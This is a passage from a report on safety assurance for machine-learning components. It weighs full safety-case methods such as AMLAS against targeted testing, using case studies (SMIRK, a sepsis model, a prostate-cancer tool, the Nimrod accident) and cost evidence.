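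Liability was a more serious problem. The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might make them liable, and the team found that legal discussions can halt a project. The team removed most of the record of which partner had done what, and added disclaimers that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. It accepts that this weakens its work. A company that assures its own product can keep such records private, so the problem may be worst for projects that publish everything.

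The data were also hard to store. They take up 185 gigabytes, while the site that hosts the code recommends less than five. None of the partners volunteered to keep the data for the long term, and AI Sweden, a non-profit organisation, agreed to do so only after lengthy negotiations. Other teams will face some version of this problem, because three of AMLAS's artefacts are the data sets themselves, and someone has to pay to keep them for as long as the safety case relies on them.

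The simulator limits what other developers can learn from SMIRK. Only scripted objects appear on the simulated road, so the detector never had to distinguish a person from a signpost or a shadow. All the pedestrians also produced the same radar signal. The team expects the data and deployment stages to change most in a real vehicle. SMIRK is therefore good evidence that people outside York can complete AMLAS, but weak evidence of how safe AMLAS would make a real car.

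### Wildfires and sepsis

The wildfire system is the other complete application. Paterson and colleagues describe a safety argument centred on two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one, and explain how each stage of AMLAS helps to control them. SMIRK's team identified much the same hazards, and most detectors will have some version of them. Since two of AMLAS's authors worked on the wildfire case, it gives less evidence than SMIRK about whether other people can follow the guidance.

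In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician. This model suggests doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, in which a severe infection causes organs to fail. It uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns from rewards, and the original model's only reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care.

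Drawing on expert opinion and the medical literature, the team defined four dangerous decisions:

- giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient who has low blood pressure and is probably short of fluid
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient who has probably had too much already

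The team then retrained the model with a penalty for each of these decisions. In 984,269 recorded decision points, human clinicians had made one of the four decisions 21,489 times. The original model recommended them 20,079 times. The retrained model recommended them 18,929 times, 12% below the clinicians' figure. Retraining reduced the number of dangerous recommendations, but most remained.

The comparison with clinicians is also uncertain. Some of their "unsafe" decisions may have been deliberate, such as leaving low blood pressure untreated in a dying patient. The team tested the model only on past records, so nobody knows how patients would have fared under its advice.

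Festor and colleagues did not address data management, which an earlier publication had covered, and they left deployment testing for later. Their work looks a lot like a targeted approach, because they identified a few hazards, tested the model against each one and retrained it. A team could plausibly have made the same improvement without the rest of AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues report that the first two stages were a significant challenge because sepsis and its treatment are so complex and uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counts as unsafe treatment and how the model could contribute to it. Even a team that plans only a few tests should set aside time for this.

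### A cancer tool in hospital use

The prostate-cancer tool, made by the company Paige, marks suspicious tissue on biopsy images and grades any cancer it finds, and a pathologist makes the final diagnosis. Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, studied its use in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) after regulators had approved it. Paterson and colleagues count this as an application of AMLAS, though Jia and colleagues set out their own four steps: map the hospital's workflow, identify the hazards, rate the risks and write the safety case.

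A comparison with the developer's hazard log suggests that Paterson and colleagues overstate the case when they cite the tool as an example of use revealing hazards missed in design. Four of the eight hazards that Jia and colleagues listed were more specific versions of a general entry already in the log, about measuring or grading the cancer wrongly. Three of those four concern a map of suspicious tissue that the version approved in the US did not have. The fourth arose because the hospital used the detection and grading modules together.

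The clearest example of a danger that came from deployment was the risk of matching results to the wrong patient. It arose because the hospital wanted to remove patients' identities before sending images to the tool. A unique link for each patient now guards against this. A developer could not easily have predicted the risk, because each of the three NHS sites connected the tool to its other computer systems differently.

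The study also found that a correct classification can mislead pathologists. In one patient, the tool rightly flagged a slide as cancerous but highlighted benign tissue instead of the 0.6-millimetre area of cancer. In an earlier study, one pathologist had correctly diagnosed cancer, then saw that the tool had highlighted a benign area and changed the diagnosis to benign. A test that only checks whether the tool classified the slide correctly would have counted that output as a success. Although the map introduced three of the hazards, it now reduces this one by showing all the suspicious areas.

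*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026) gives results from the wider NHS study, covering 1,613 cases. Pathologists reported 1,049 of these with the tool's help. When they used it to check their own reading, they changed the diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients, and Browning, Colling and colleagues judge that five of these changes could have affected treatment. The figures suggest that the tool is useful, but they do not show whether the safety case prevented any harm.

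### Newer work on vehicles and reinforcement learning

The AI Clinician's team had to adapt AMLAS guidance that was mainly for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) now offers AMLAS-RL, a version for reinforcement learning.

Work on vehicles has also moved beyond recognising pedestrians. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) discusses several recent methods, including AMLAS and AMLAS-RL, and reports that teams have applied some of them to driving. One application covers trajectory prediction in Baidu's open-source Apollo system, and another covers reinforcement-learning components in Quanser's autonomous vehicles. People can label a pedestrian in a photograph but may disagree about the best way to drive past one, so these components are in that respect harder to assure than a pedestrian detector.

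*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for having little software to automate tasks such as managing evidence and generating the safety case. It also criticises the methodology for concentrating on development, so that it does not fully cover systems that keep learning in use. SMIRK makes the first criticism plausible, because its team had to keep 34 artefacts consistent, and software could catch mistakes such as the two different limits for missed frames.

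### Nobody has published the hours

The SMIRK and sepsis papers do not report person-hours. SMIRK's two years are a poor measure of the effort AMLAS takes, because the team was also designing the braking system, generating the data, learning the methodology and preparing everything for publication. Neither paper compares AMLAS with a targeted approach, and Paterson and colleagues cite no such comparison in their review of AMLAS applications. Their own case studies are still under way and are meant to provide qualitative insights.

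A company therefore cannot use these projects to estimate what AMLAS would cost or to decide which stages are most worth the effort. It is also unknown whether AMLAS finds problems that a cheaper approach would miss. SMIRK's reviewers added two useful requirements, but a one-day workshop might have produced the same two. A team running a few tests might equally never have split its results by type of pedestrian, and so could not have noticed the construction worker.

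The published cases may also give too favourable a picture. A team that abandoned AMLAS halfway has little reason to write a paper about it, so readers can't tell from four completed projects how many teams gave up.

A modest study would be enough for a fair comparison. Two similar teams could take the same component, with one following AMLAS and the other running tests of its choice for a fixed number of days. Both would log their hours, and a third group would then look for faults each had missed. SMIRK's code, data and safety case are public, so researchers could start by giving its detector to a second team for 20 days and seeing whether that team finds the problem with the construction worker.

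## What selected techniques miss, and whether a safety case catches it

SMIRK's team overlooked a problem that its own safety case documented. Supporters of full safety cases argue that the structure exposes gaps in the evidence. Critics reply that a safety case can also hide those gaps, and a 2006 aircraft accident supports their view to some extent.

### Four techniques and two empty rows

In another version of the warehouse robot example, the developers never sketched a safety argument. They listed four hazards in a workshop. They then tested the detector on images of different groups of people, repeated the tests with darker images, added a monitor that stops the robot when the camera image is too dark, and ran a four-week pilot. This table is invented.

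| Hazard | Tests on groups of people | Tests in dim light | Monitor | Four-week pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot hits someone standing in an aisle | Found 97% of people | Found 95% at half the normal light | Stops the robot in the dark | No collisions |
| The robot hits someone kneeling at a low shelf | EMPTY: no images of people kneeling | EMPTY: the same images, darkened | EMPTY: the picture is bright, so the monitor does nothing | No collisions, but nobody counted how often people knelt |
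| A loaded robot stops on a ramp and rolls back | EMPTY | EMPTY | EMPTY: nobody tested the stop on a slope | EMPTY: the floor was flat |
| The robot parks across a fire exit | EMPTY | EMPTY | EMPTY | EMPTY: nobody recorded where it parked |

Eleven of the 16 cells are empty. Some empty cells are expected, since no test on photographs could reveal anything about ramps. An entirely empty row is a concern because it means that none of the techniques produced evidence on that subject. This team finished everything it planned and still has no evidence about the ramp or the fire exit.

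The workshop found the fire-exit hazard, but nobody turned it into a requirement, such as a rule that the robot must not stop within two metres of a fire door. The people choosing the tests were working on the detector, which has nothing to do with this hazard. Aviation has had a similar problem. Rushby (2016) notes that faults in software requirements had caused several aircraft incidents, while mistakes in implementing the software had caused none.

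The kneeling hazard is a mismatch between the test set and the operating context. The photographs show people standing and walking, but warehouse staff also crouch to reach low shelves. The 97% score is correct for the test set, which doesn't represent the people in the warehouse.

On the ramp, the safeguard creates the danger by stopping the robot. The developers checked that the monitor sends a stop command in the dark, but not what a fully loaded robot does next. A second monitor would increase the danger because the robot would stop on ramps more often.

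The table also can't show a hazard that nobody listed. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that complex systems often fail because parts that work correctly interact in unexpected ways, and that engineers often miss these interactions because they draw the system's boundary too narrowly. They cite a study in which STPA, a hazard analysis technique, revealed previously unrecognised hazards in both a system for monitoring drug prescriptions and face recognition in criminal justice. A team can use STPA on its own, so improving the targeted work can also add missing rows.

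### Why more testing may not close the gap

For rare failures, the number of tests needed to close a gap soon becomes impractical. Suppose the robot fails in a fraction *p* of its encounters with people, and a team observes *n* independent encounters without a failure.

1. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
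2. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* encounters would be less than 5%. With 300 failure-free encounters, the team can therefore support a failure rate of at most 1%. To support a rate of at most one in a million, it needs about three million failure-free encounters, which would take one robot almost six years of continuous operation at one encounter a minute. If the robot fails once during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the team needs about 4.7 million encounters to support the same claim.

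The formula also depends on the trials being independent and representative, and it is easy to break both conditions without noticing.

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces three million frames in about 28 hours. But if the robot spends ten seconds approaching one person, the 300 frames it records are nearly the same picture, so they are much closer to one trial than to 300.

Conditions also change. Suppose the robot hits one in 50 of the kneeling people it meets, but nobody knelt during the team's three million trials. If one in 1,000 encounters at a new site involves someone kneeling, the failure rate there will be at least one in 50,000, 20 times what the team promised. The original calculation still holds for the original site.

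Changing the model also undermines the trial count. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that suppliers may update a model without notice. A customer may therefore never complete three million trials of the same version.

Testing is still necessary. Carnegie Mellon University's *Assurance Cases* (2008) quotes the US National Research Council, which called testing indispensable but said that testing and code review alone cannot justify claims of extraordinarily high dependability. For very rare failures, a team also needs to point to features of the design, such as a simple guard that can override the AI. Even three million perfect encounters in the aisles would provide no evidence for the ramp and fire exit rows.

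### Would a full methodology have found these gaps?

A safety case should have caught these problems. Under SACE, the team would have written a requirement for the fire exit when it set rules for safe behaviour, and somebody should have asked about emergency stops on ramps when the team searched the design for hazards. When an AMLAS team justified its data, a reviewer who had worked in a warehouse would probably have asked about people kneeling.

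But in each case the step closes the gap only if it is done carefully. A team can fill in every part of a safety case without that care, and 14 people died in the best-known example.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and everyone on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry, concluded that fuel had touched a very hot duct, most likely after a tank overflowed during air-to-air refuelling. The design flaws behind the fire dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

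The aircraft had a safety case. According to a passage from the Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, it took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems did most of the analysis, a project team at the Ministry of Defence finished it, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The Review's executive summary, which a training firm has republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how all three failed:

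- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct, number H73, was both. At the handover meetings, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task.
- The project team did not read BAE's reports carefully. It later rated H73 as "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

People at all three organisations assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave added that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped with the safety case and very few people there knew it existed.

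The Review says that the safety case missed the key dangers, but the details don't clearly favour either safety cases or targeted techniques. H73 was in the hazard log, marked "Open", which meant much the same as EMPTY in the robot's table. Anyone who looked could have seen the gap, so better structure would not have helped much. The Review also found that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. That is plausible, but a careful analysis of this one hazard could also have prevented it, without a wider safety argument.

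The Nimrod safety case was also hard to write because the aircraft was already decades old. Haddon-Cave agreed with two York researchers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that it is counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that engineers should have written during development. For an old system, they would instead look for the hazards, check whether the controls are adequate, and decide where to spend money on reducing risk. A company whose customer asks for a safety case after its AI product is finished is in a similar position and could follow the same advice.

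Haddon-Cave listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases, and several of them affect coverage. Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote very long documents. Auditors checked that people had followed the process, not whether the argument was good. He had also seen Goal Structuring Notation diagrams that were yards long, and warned that people take false comfort from complexity. The inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard several of the same complaints, so these faults were not confined to the Nimrod.

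Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them. He wanted them shorter, written in-house with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renamed "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

### Does arguing for safety hide danger?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is much more critical of safety cases. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, she describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. Her example is the Nimrod, and she says the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor. That is a fair reading of how people used the Nimrod safety case, but the report's author still wanted to keep the method.

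Her deeper objection concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and ignore the rest. This is one of the main criticisms researchers draw from Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a 2011 working paper. A team that sets out to argue that its robot is safe has started with the conclusion, so it will tend to notice the 97% and overlook the missing photographs. A regulator who reads the finished argument may show the same bias, even though the regulator's job is to look for flaws in it.

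*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply hosted on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, says that Leveson did not substantiate her criticism and that published data, from the North Sea for example, do not support it. The reply accepts that her paper contains useful reminders of the limits of safety cases. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why assessors in civil aerospace, who mostly work without safety cases, do not suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and sees no sign of systematic bias in how assessors treat them. These responses rest on the impressions of experienced people rather than on measurements.

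Confirmation bias is surely a real problem for safety cases, but it is not a reason to prefer targeted techniques. A team that picks its own tests can pick the ones it expects to pass, and its report will contain no claim about fire exits for a reader to question. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins all work at York and have every reason to defend safety cases. Their paper *Safety Cases* rejects the idea that people only ever write them at the end of a project, but it accepts confirmation bias as a credible criticism.

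### Writing down the case against

The usual remedy is independent review, but appointing a reviewer is not enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and still failed. The reviewer needs time to read the evidence, enough knowledge to question it, and the authority to withhold approval.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, argues that review at the end comes too late, because developers who leave criticism to others keep looking for evidence that they are right. In his method, developers build the argument one level at a time. After each level, they look for serious challenges to it and deal with those before going further. A challenge can be evidence that a claim is false, such as an accident of a type that the developers called impossible. It can also be a flaw in the reasoning that leaves the claim unproven. For example, a team may have found every hazard,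 but if its search method was poor, nobody has a good reason to believe that it did.

Hawkins's worked example is an insulin pump. Its hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The argument is that the pump is safe because the developers have dealt with all three. He finds five challenges at this first level.

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump that the factory makes | Add an argument for trusting the document |
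| Someone may modify the pump | Reject the challenge, because tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Hospital staff may not use the pump as the guide describes | Require evidence from hospitals that staff follow the guide |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | Justify how the team made the log, and give users a way to report new hazards |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which are not in the log | Add the hazard to the log |

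The last challenge is the important one because it finds a missing row, but only because somebody knew about the earlier pumps. The method gives that person a chance to speak up but can't supply the knowledge. Adding an entry to the log is also just a start, as H73 showed, and Hawkins treats it as only the immediate response.

He recommends leaving the answered challenges in the safety case so that readers can see what the team considered. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) similarly advise developers to search vigorously for reasons why the case might be wrong, and to record each doubt and how they resolved it. This helps reviewers and saves the team from going over the same doubt twice. The record should also include doubts that the team could not resolve, since a safety case with no remaining doubts is probably incomplete.

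These remedies make sense, and a team can use them without a full methodology. For the robot, someone could spend an hour trying to prove each row of the table wrong. But Hawkins illustrates his method with a simplified example and does not test whether developers find more hazards with it than without it.

### What studies have found

NASA paid for the most direct attempt to find out whether assurance cases work. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015) describes twelve uses of assurance cases from a range of fields. *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017) examines seven common claims about the benefits of assurance cases. *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security* (Winstead, 2025) summarises the results.

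| Claim about assurance cases | Result, in Winstead's summary |
|---|---|
| They succeed where they are suitable | Well founded in history and expert consensus |
| They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone | Easy to substantiate |
| They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did | Appears well supported |
| They organise information more effectively | True with caveats, because the rigour of the notation makes them harder to read |
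| They meet modern certification challenges | Largely well supported, especially for complex or novel systems |
| They offer an efficient route to certification | Maybe, once an organisation has experience |
| They are a practical way to establish due diligence | Appears well founded |

The claim about comprehensiveness is the most relevant to coverage, and it did well. But none of the seven claims is that assurance cases prevent accidents. The claim that they succeed "where suitable" is also hard to disprove, because anyone can explain a failure by saying the project was unsuitable.

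The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Habli and colleagues note that the results come entirely from published literature and interviews, and that the literature contains very little systematic empirical work. Expert consensus is worth something, but the experts in this field have mostly built their careers on assurance cases. Habli and colleagues regard other reports of large projects that succeeded with safety cases as little more than detailed anecdotes. They conclude that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak, as Sujan and colleagues had found earlier.

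The evidence that safety cases help is weak, but that doesn't show they have no benefit, and the main alternative is not much better understood. Rushby admits in *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments* that nobody really knows why DO-178C, the aviation software standard, works. DO-178C has a good safety record, but that record comes from conventional software.

Habli and colleagues describe a study that could settle part of the question by comparing three ways of assuring aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the usual DO-178C documents. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well engineers understood how software could contribute to hazards, then count software-related safety events over five years of operation. One plausible result is that a more rigorous argument makes hardly any difference for the wheel brakes of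 a piloted aircraft, where engineers know the problem well, but reduces incidents when an unmanned aircraft taxis by itself.

Such a study would be expensive, and few companies would pay to assure the same system twice. Accidents are also rare, so the 3/*n* problem applies here too: a few dozen projects without an accident would be very weak evidence about which method is safer. Habli and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to observe real projects closely and record how a safety case changes what engineers do. A safety case probably does more good if it leads to a design change than if it only describes the finished design.

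Newer work has mostly produced more methods. Lee and colleagues, for instance, offer reusable templates for AI safety cases and apply them to a government system that evaluates tenders. This example shows that the templates can be used, but not how many dangers they catch.

### Where the structure earns its place

A structured argument helps most with the type of gap in the robot's table, where somebody knows about a danger but the people who choose the tests never hear about it. Such gaps become more likely as a project grows. Four people in one room may remember the fire exit, but on the Nimrod, two companies and a ministry passed the work between them for years.

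Winstead considers a checklist or prescriptive standard preferable when the technology is well established, the design is simple and the consequences of failure are limited, but an assurance case necessary when the system is novel, complex or dangerous. This dividing line is reasonable and fits what Habli and colleagues expect their study would find, though it is based on judgement rather than measurement.

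A team below that line can still copy the most valuable part of the structure by keeping a coverage table and reading it row by row. It should also forbid anyone to release the system while a hazard that could kill someone is still open, a rule the Nimrod's managers lacked. The rule takes almost no effort to write down, and it would have stopped H73 at the first handover meeting.

More structure will not reveal hazards that nobody has listed. The best sources for these are people who will work beside the system and records of what went wrong with similar products. The warehouse team could spend a night shift watching where people kneel, which would cost less than another thousand photographs and be more likely to add a hazard to the list.

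## Cost, rework and return on investment

A targeted technique, such as watching a night shift to see where people kneel, can cost as little as one person's wages. A full methodology can occupy several specialists for months, so a developer needs some idea of what it costs and saves. Published work on SMIRK and the AI Clinician does not report the hours their teams worked. The most useful figures come from older industries, and many are estimates.

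### What a developer pays for

| Cost | Full methodology | Targeted techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Safety engineers, model developers and domain experts throughout development | From a few hours for a workshop to months for a large red-teaming exercise |
| Training | Safety engineering, machine learning and the methodology itself | One technique at a time |
| Data | Separate sets for development, internal tests and verification, plus storage for as long as the safety case relies on them | A fresh test set, sometimes a small one |
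| Independent review | Someone reads the whole argument and its evidence | Someone checks one result |
| Delay | The release waits for the slowest piece of evidence | Days or weeks, unless a buyer later asks for more |
| Upkeep | The team updates the evidence and the argument after each change | The team reruns its tests |

*What Is the Cost of AI Ethics?* (Kemell and Vakkuri, 2024) borrows four cost categories from research on software quality. Prevention includes training and design reviews, and appraisal includes tests and audits. Internal failure means rework before release, and external failure means problems after release, such as support calls, lawsuits and damages. Developers spend money on prevention and appraisal in the hope of spending less on failures.

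They also looked at three small projects that tried to build ethical software. In one, three ethics experts, four developers and six potential users attended a 90-minute training workshop, which took nearly 20 person-hours in total. Nobody recorded how long the developers then spent applying what they had learned, so the project's total effort is unknown. In another, the customer had asked for ethical software, but the ethics activities were cut when the project economised towards the end.

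### How long a safety case takes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted makers of infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs to patients, to submit an assurance case. Its draft guidance listed 56 hazards. A 2014 notice in the Federal Register records a disagreement over how long one case would take to prepare.

| Who made the estimate | Time for one assurance case |
|---|---|
| FDA, in 2010 | 56 hours |
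| FDA, after a comment from the public | 112 hours |
| A commenter, for an experienced team | 560 hours |
| Manufacturers, in an informal survey | 12.83 person-months on average, 36 at most |

None of the four figures is a measurement. At 160 hours a month, the survey average is about 2,050 hours, or 18 times the FDA's final figure. The FDA declined to use the survey because nobody had specified how many hours were in a month. Part of the gap arises because the FDA left out work that manufacturers already had to do under other rules, such as finding and reducing hazards. A company with a mature safety process should therefore expect a much smaller extra cost than a start-up that has to create one.

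Spending on Britain's offshore safety cases is better documented. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, includes figures from 19 companies for 1992 to 1995. They spent or committed £971 million in all:

- £134.5 million (14%) on preparing the safety cases
- £779.6 million (80%) on remedial work, such as temporary refuges, gas detection and moving the living quarters
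- £56.7 million (6%) on management systems, safety departments and training

The companies found it hard to separate this spending from the cost of other changes made after the Piper Alpha explosion, and most left out some of their managers' time. Even so, the proportions are a useful warning against budgeting only for writing the document. The repairs count as an extra cost of the full methodology only if a cheaper technique, such as a hazard workshop, would have missed the faults, since otherwise the company would have had to pay for the same repairs anyway.

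HSE also compared the calculated risk on 13 installations before and after the planned work. Expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. However, the figures come from the safety cases themselves, and three old platforms account for 82% of the reduction. HSE also says the regulations were probably not the only cause.

Independent review adds to the cost. HSE's *Cost recovery for offshore activities*, a guide to what the regulator charges for, gives example times for assessing one safety case. A small, usually unstaffed gas installation took 133 hours, a drilling rig 281, and an oil complex with about 80 people on board 629. A simple product is therefore cheaper to review, though 133 hours is still more than three weeks of one person's work.

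*Lightweight AI Governance (LAIG) Framework for SMEs* (Młodawski and Wolniak) cites a European Commission estimate that a 50-person company would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one AI system comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's requirements only partly overlap with those of a safety case, so the estimate is only a rough guide to what a safety case would cost.

### Do late fixes really cost more?

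The usual financial argument for early assurance is that mistakes cost more the longer they stay in the system. The FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a statement supporting its infusion-pump proposal, asserts that building the assurance case alongside the device will reduce the cost of fixing a finished design, but gives no measurements.

McConnell (2001) points out that changing one sentence in a requirements document can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of instructions. His rule of thumb is that mistakes in requirements cost 10 to 100 times as much to remove late as to remove early.

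The classic figures on the cost of fixing mistakes late come from Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which used data from IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. In one version, a requirements mistake that costs 1 unit to fix immediately costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. In another, the cost rises a hundredfold before delivery on large projects, and less steeply on small ones. Boehm and Basili wrote in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive as an early one, but closer to 5 times for small, non-critical systems.

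A NASA analysis by Stecklein and colleagues gives even higher figures for projects on the scale of a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. A requirements error that costs 1 unit to fix immediately costs 21 to 78 units during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 units once the system is in operation.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation for such numbers back to Boehm's book or his related work. The NASA team had listed nine earlier sources as studies of error costs, but only Boehm's book contained data from real projects, and several of the others were made-up examples.

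They then tested the idea on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their time by the minute and recorded 47,376 defects. For each defect, they looked at when a developer introduced it, when someone removed it, and how long the removal took. The table compares their results for requirements mistakes with Boehm's ratios.

| When the team fixed the mistake | Boehm's relative cost | Median time in Menzies and colleagues' data |
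|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 1 | 13 minutes |
| Design review | 5 | 10 minutes |
| Code inspection | 10 | 13 minutes |
| Testing | 50 | 10 minutes in unit tests, 33 in integration tests, 24 in system tests |

The slowest stage took about two and a half times as long as the first, but times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. In all the comparisons by Menzies and colleagues, only one later stage differed statistically from the earlier ones, and it took three times as long. The slowest tenth of fixes showed no large increase either. They conclude that the effect may exist on some projects but is not a general law.

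This is good evidence against putting a multiplier of 50 or 100 into a business case. It is weaker evidence against early assurance, for several reasons:

- All 171 teams used the Team Software Process, a method that includes careful personal and group reviews. They removed 44% of their defects before coding began. The study therefore shows what late fixes cost in disciplined projects, and a team that skips early reviews may fare worse.
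- The data stop before delivery, so they leave out recalls, lawsuits and injuries.
- Most of the projects were small, with a typical length of about two months. They included 19 in aviation and 15 in medical devices, but there were too few of any one kind to analyse separately.
- The study did not record how serious each defect was.

Menzies and colleagues themselves say the effect may persist in high-assurance software and complex designs, which are the systems most likely to need a full methodology. They also mention a million-line missile-defence system on which the cost of fixes rose only slowly. Boehm credited this to the developers' early work on the riskiest parts of the design. If he was right, the project supports doing some work early, but not necessarily all of it.

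### Why data may be harder to repair than code

The 171 projects were conventional software, and there are reasons to think that faults in training data behave differently. Suppose SMIRK's team had noticed that its system often rejected construction workers. To repair it, the team would have had to:

1. produce and label new images of construction workers, and record how it did so
2. retrain the models, which could change their behaviour on everyone else too
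3. verify the new versions on fresh images
4. repeat the tests of the whole braking system and update the safety case

A programmer who corrects one line of code can often show that most of the program is unaffected and keep the earlier test results. A team that retrains a model has much less reason to trust its old results. SMIRK's team could have generated its images in a simulator, but a company that needs more scans of a rare cancer may have to wait months for enough patients.

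A missing record of where data came from (its provenance) can be worse. Suppose a company removed patients' identities from its scans without recording which scans belonged to the same person. Some patients may be in both the training and the test data, which would make the test score too high. Nobody can check, so the company may have to replace the test set. Keeping an anonymous patient number would have taken very little work at the start, but the company can't recreate the link if the hospital has deleted it.

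Some data faults cost little to address. A developer whose images contain no snow can exclude snow from the operating context, if customers will accept that. A prototype can also reveal some faults at low cost, and SMIRK's team found that prototyping sped up its later safety work.

A company can measure its own repair costs. Boehm and Basili recommend recording the effort that goes into each fix. The company could keep the same kind of log for data faults, noting when each fault arose, when someone found it, and how many hours, new labels and days of delay the repair took. A dozen entries would be a better guide to the company's costs than a ratio from 1981.

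### A break-even rule

A full methodology pays for itself when:

**extra cost < rework saved + expected harm avoided + delay or lost sales avoided**

Each term is relative to what the developer would otherwise do, which is usually to run a few targeted techniques. Comparing the methodology with no assurance at all would exaggerate its benefit. Expected harm avoided is the reduction in the chance of an accident multiplied by what the accident would cost.

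The three cases below are invented, and all amounts are in thousands of pounds.

| Case | Extra cost | Saving | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document-search tool | 260 | 45 | −215 |
| Radiology start-up | 400 | 250 (150 rework, 100 harm) | −150 |
| Radiology start-up whose buyer demands a safety case | 400 | 550 (the same, plus 300 from avoiding delayed sales) | +150 |
| Braking system, counting all the harm | 1,200 | 1,800 (600 rework, 1,200 harm) | +600 |
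| Braking system, if the developer bears a fifth of the harm | 1,200 | 840 (600 rework, 240 harm) | −360 |

The document-search tool helps office staff find company policies. When it returns a bad result, they lose a few minutes and search again. The saving would have to be nearly six times as large to justify the cost, so even a big error in the estimates would not change the conclusion. The company should run a few tests and spend the rest of the money elsewhere.

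Whether the methodology pays for the radiology start-up depends on its customers. Boehm and Basili estimated in 2001 that software projects spend 40 to 50% of their effort on avoidable rework. If the start-up loses 45% of a £1 million development budget this way and the methodology prevents a third of that, it saves £150,000. Adding the savings from reduced harm brings the total to £250,000, which is less than the methodology's £400,000 cost. If a hospital will not buy without a safety case, the methodology brings a further £300,000 and comfortably covers its cost. If the start-up is unsure whether the hospital will demand one, it breaks even at a 50% chance, so the methodology pays if the demand is more likely than not.

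For the braking system, most of the benefit is harm avoided. The figure of 1,200 could come from cutting the chance of a £12 million accident and recall from 15% to 5%. Nobody has measured how far AMLAS or SACE reduces accidents, so the ten-point cut is a guess. With a three-point cut, the harm avoided would be only 360, and the methodology would cost more than it returned even with all the harm counted. It would break even at a five-point cut. Giving a decision-maker that threshold and asking whether it seems plausible is more honest than presenting 1,200 as a forecast.

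The rework figure is uncertain too, because two techniques may catch the same fault. Boehm and Basili ask whether a company that invests in three quality methods is paying for the same defects "to be removed three times", and say the available data are not enough to tell. The comparison also depends on which targeted techniques the developer chooses, and nobody has a reliable way to choose the best set.

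The result can also change with how many years the developer counts. Boehm and Basili estimate that highly dependable software costs about 50% more to develop than undependable software. But it costs 15% less to maintain than to develop, while undependable software costs 50% more. They assume that development makes up 30% of a typical product's lifetime cost and maintenance 70%. If undependable software costs 1 unit to develop, the weighted costs are:

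- **undependable software:** 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.35
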